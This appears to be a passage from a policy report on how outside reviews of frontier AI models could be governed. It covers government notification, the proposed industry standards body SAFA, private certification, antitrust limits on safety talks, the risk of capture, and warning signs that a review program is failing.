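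Foreign developers could join in stages. A French company could take part in almost everything, though the contract would also have to meet EU competition law. Chinese developers are harder to include because export controls may cover dangerous test methods, and because American companies have accused several of these developers of copying models. The review body can still test Chinese open-weight models without the developers' cooperation and send them the results. It should also share lessons with them, since a biology filter that fails in a Chinese model can put people in other countries at risk.

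### When to tell a government

The review body should notify a government on day 1 if a released model gives dangerous help that anyone could obtain. If a model has a serious flaw but nobody outside A can use it, the body could wait until day 30 and send a notice only if A has not fixed the flaw. Minor flaws can go into a yearly summary. A would still have to file any incident report that the law requires of it.

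The best recipient in the United States is probably the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models. It has technical staff and does not impose fines. But CAISI could pass a notice to another agency, and A would worry most about the FTC. A written agreement with CAISI should list the permitted uses of a notice and the other governments CAISI may warn, such as Brazil's for the Portuguese flaw.

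The day-1 rule is a compromise between having the review body tell officials about every finding, which would lead A to show reviewers as little as possible, and having it tell them nothing, which could let A leave a dangerous flaw open for three months without their knowledge. The rule will sometimes produce a notice that turns out to be unnecessary.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

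Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an industry body that could take on some of this work. On July 14, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a US-led standards body modeled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Two days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Hassabis, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei all wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before public release.

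The companies first wanted the government to take part. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it (李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). The White House then told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves first. Zuckerberg also reportedly advised President Trump against the companies' own standards body (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026). On September 15, OpenAI publicly confirmed the work (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

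Nine days later, The Information reported the plan to go ahead without the government, under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December 2026.

SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing, but 李 reports that some members doubted it had enough resources.

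The plan is much vaguer about governance. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers. The companies also do not appear to have published rules on confidentiality, redaction or disputes, so we cannot tell who at SAFA would learn about A's Portuguese flaw, or whether B would.

According to 金融界, the companies have approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. He was a White House AI adviser until June and previously a partner at the venture capital firm a16z. 李 lists other people the group has considered for senior posts, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and President Biden's former science adviser Arati Prabhakar, though the group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

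Two possible scientific advisers are well qualified but have conflicts of interest. Beth Barnes runs METR, which might apply to SAFA for certification as an auditor. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Both could help SAFA write standards, but they shouldn't help it decide which auditors qualify while they hold their current roles.

Comparing SAFA to FINRA also makes the plan look stronger than it is. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the industry, and firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to it. Its bylaws require more public governors than industry ones, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. SAFA membership would be voluntary, and no commission would oversee it. Until that changes, SAFA would be more like a trade association with a testing program.

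SAFA could still be useful in a narrower role, writing common definitions, such as what counts as blocking a request, and setting qualifications for reviewers. One of the antitrust specialists the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted thought a standards organization might address safety concerns effectively under current law. A separate body should carry out the reviews, because SAFA's founders would otherwise set the standards, choose the reviewers and be reviewed themselves.

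### Dean Ball's private regulators

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, proposed a stronger arrangement in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under his plan, a government agency would license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers that met them. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would in return be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models.

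This would give A a strong reason to fix its filter. If the private body withdrew its certificate, anyone harmed by a customer who had used the Portuguese flaw could sue A. No competitor would have to agree to anything, so the certificate would create fewer antitrust problems than a joint promise to pause.

The bodies would compete for developers' business, and A might choose the most lenient one. Ball answers that the government could revoke a careless body's license, and its clients would then lose their legal protection. That gives developers a reason to avoid a body with a poor reputation. But officials may hesitate to take such a drastic step against a body that certifies half the industry. A certifier's mistake would also hurt victims, who could not sue a certified developer over misuse even if its filter had been bad all along. Congress or a state legislature would have to pass the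 plan, and the protection from lawsuits would be the most controversial part.

### Safety talks without an exemption

For now, Hanley and Rao would organize safety talks under existing antitrust law. Unlike Ball's plan, theirs needs no new protection from lawsuits and would not have to wait for S. 5105.

AI developers could adopt the routines that trade associations already use for meetings between competitors. A lawyer approves a written agenda, attends the meeting and stops the conversation if anyone mentions prices or launch plans, and someone takes accurate minutes. The developers could also exclude anyone with a commercial job and publish a summary within a month, so that smaller firms can see what the large ones discussed.

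OpenAI's Chris Lehane has cited the airlines as a precedent for companies helping each other on safety without an antitrust waiver, Claims Journal reports. The airlines show that competitors can share safety information, but the FAA can also order an airline to act on it. Talks between A, B and C could produce the idea of testing in Portuguese and would be a good way to agree on the form of a review, but they could not make A fix anything.

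### The risk of capture

A body that developers fund and staff may come to protect them. Stan reports that Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI the same week the SAFA plan became public, and that former Meta executive Nick Clegg also criticized the idea. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, wants to ensure that AI labs' decisions serve the public interest. One of the Chamber's specialists went further, arguing that the major developers have already shown they lack incentives to keep AI safe, and preferred regulation in advance.

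Independent board members, advance funding and automatic publication would reduce the risk of capture but not remove it. Reviewers may want jobs at the companies they review, and the developers know far more about their own systems than any board member will. The critics are right that SAFA, as reported so far, has no convincing protection against capture.

A weak private body could also give lawmakers an excuse to do nothing. 李 quotes someone involved in the Frontier Model Forum's work as warning that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new organization. To guard against that, the review body's founding documents could require it to close after three years unless an outside evaluation found that its reviews had led to real fixes. The founders should also publicly support giving a regulator the power to act on its findings. A private review is still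 worth having because it could find the Portuguese flaw this year, while a federal regulator may not exist for several years.

### The risk of shutting out competitors

The largest developers could also use a safety standard to keep others out. Another of the Chamber's specialists warned that industries have a long history of justifying anticompetitive standards as safety measures. 李 reports similar fears about SAFA, especially for developers of open models. Meta and many of those developers would probably not face SAFA's first round of evaluations, but standards written by the founders could apply to them later.

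Sharing information within a group can also exclude firms outside it. A ProMarket article raised this concern about Project Glasswing, whose 40 or so members share technical data and could use an advanced model to secure their own systems before competitors could. The article warns that a court could treat such a group as a joint refusal to deal with outsiders, which can be illegal per se.

In *Associated Press v United States* (1945), the US Supreme Court struck down rules that let member newspapers keep their local competitors out of the news agency. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v Pacific Stationery* (1985), it held that expelling a member from a buying cooperative was not automatically illegal unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that firms needed in order to compete. A review body that included all the leading developers might meet that description. To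 avoid excluding a competitor illegally, it should admit any developer that accepts its published terms, give reasons for every refusal and let the applicant appeal to someone outside the industry.

Publishing the standards is just as important. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes complaints about a federal framework that officials had shown to companies but not to the public. A startup cannot prepare for a test without knowing its standards. The review body can publish what it measures and the pass mark while keeping the actual biology requests secret.

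Zuckerberg and Huang have commercial reasons to oppose new rules, so their objections deserve some skepticism, but the founders of SAFA have commercial reasons too. Open membership and published standards would help in either case, and would be only a small burden on an honest founder.

### Signs that the arrangement is failing

A failing review program may keep publishing reports on schedule. The review body should have an outside auditor look for these signs every quarter and publish the results:

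| Sign | Where to look | When to worry |
|---|---|---|
| No adverse findings | Past verdicts | Ten clean reviews in a row |
| Late submissions | The data room's log | Key files arrive in the last week, twice running |
| Heavy redaction | The neutral lawyer's record of cuts | Readers cannot see most of the evidence behind a verdict |
| Commercial staff on distribution lists | Names checked against current job titles | Even one, unless someone removes the name and finds out what the person read |
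| Flaws that return | Retests in the next review | A flaw A said it had fixed is back |
| Reviewers hired by developers | Staff records | Two in a year |
| No questions from rivals | Submissions from B and C | None for two reviews |

Some of these have innocent explanations. Files may arrive late because A's engineers are dealing with an emergency, and a review of a new kind of safeguard may need more redactions than usual. A sales manager may stay on a list because nobody updated it after a promotion.

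A run of clean reviews is hard to interpret. If each review had a 30% chance of finding a serious flaw, the probability of ten clean ones in a row would be 0.7^10, or about 3%. So either the safeguards have become very good or the reviewers are missing things.

The review body can test how well its reviewers find flaws by planting some. The director could ask one engineer at A to switch off the filter for a single language, on a copy that only the reviewers use, and tell nobody else. If the reviewers find four out of five planted flaws over a few years, their clean verdicts are useful evidence. If 30% of systems have a serious flaw, a clean verdict from reviewers who catch 80% of such flaws lowers the chance that a system has one to about 8%. A clean verdict from reviewers who catch only 20% lowers it to about 26%, so A's customers would have learned almost nothing from the review.
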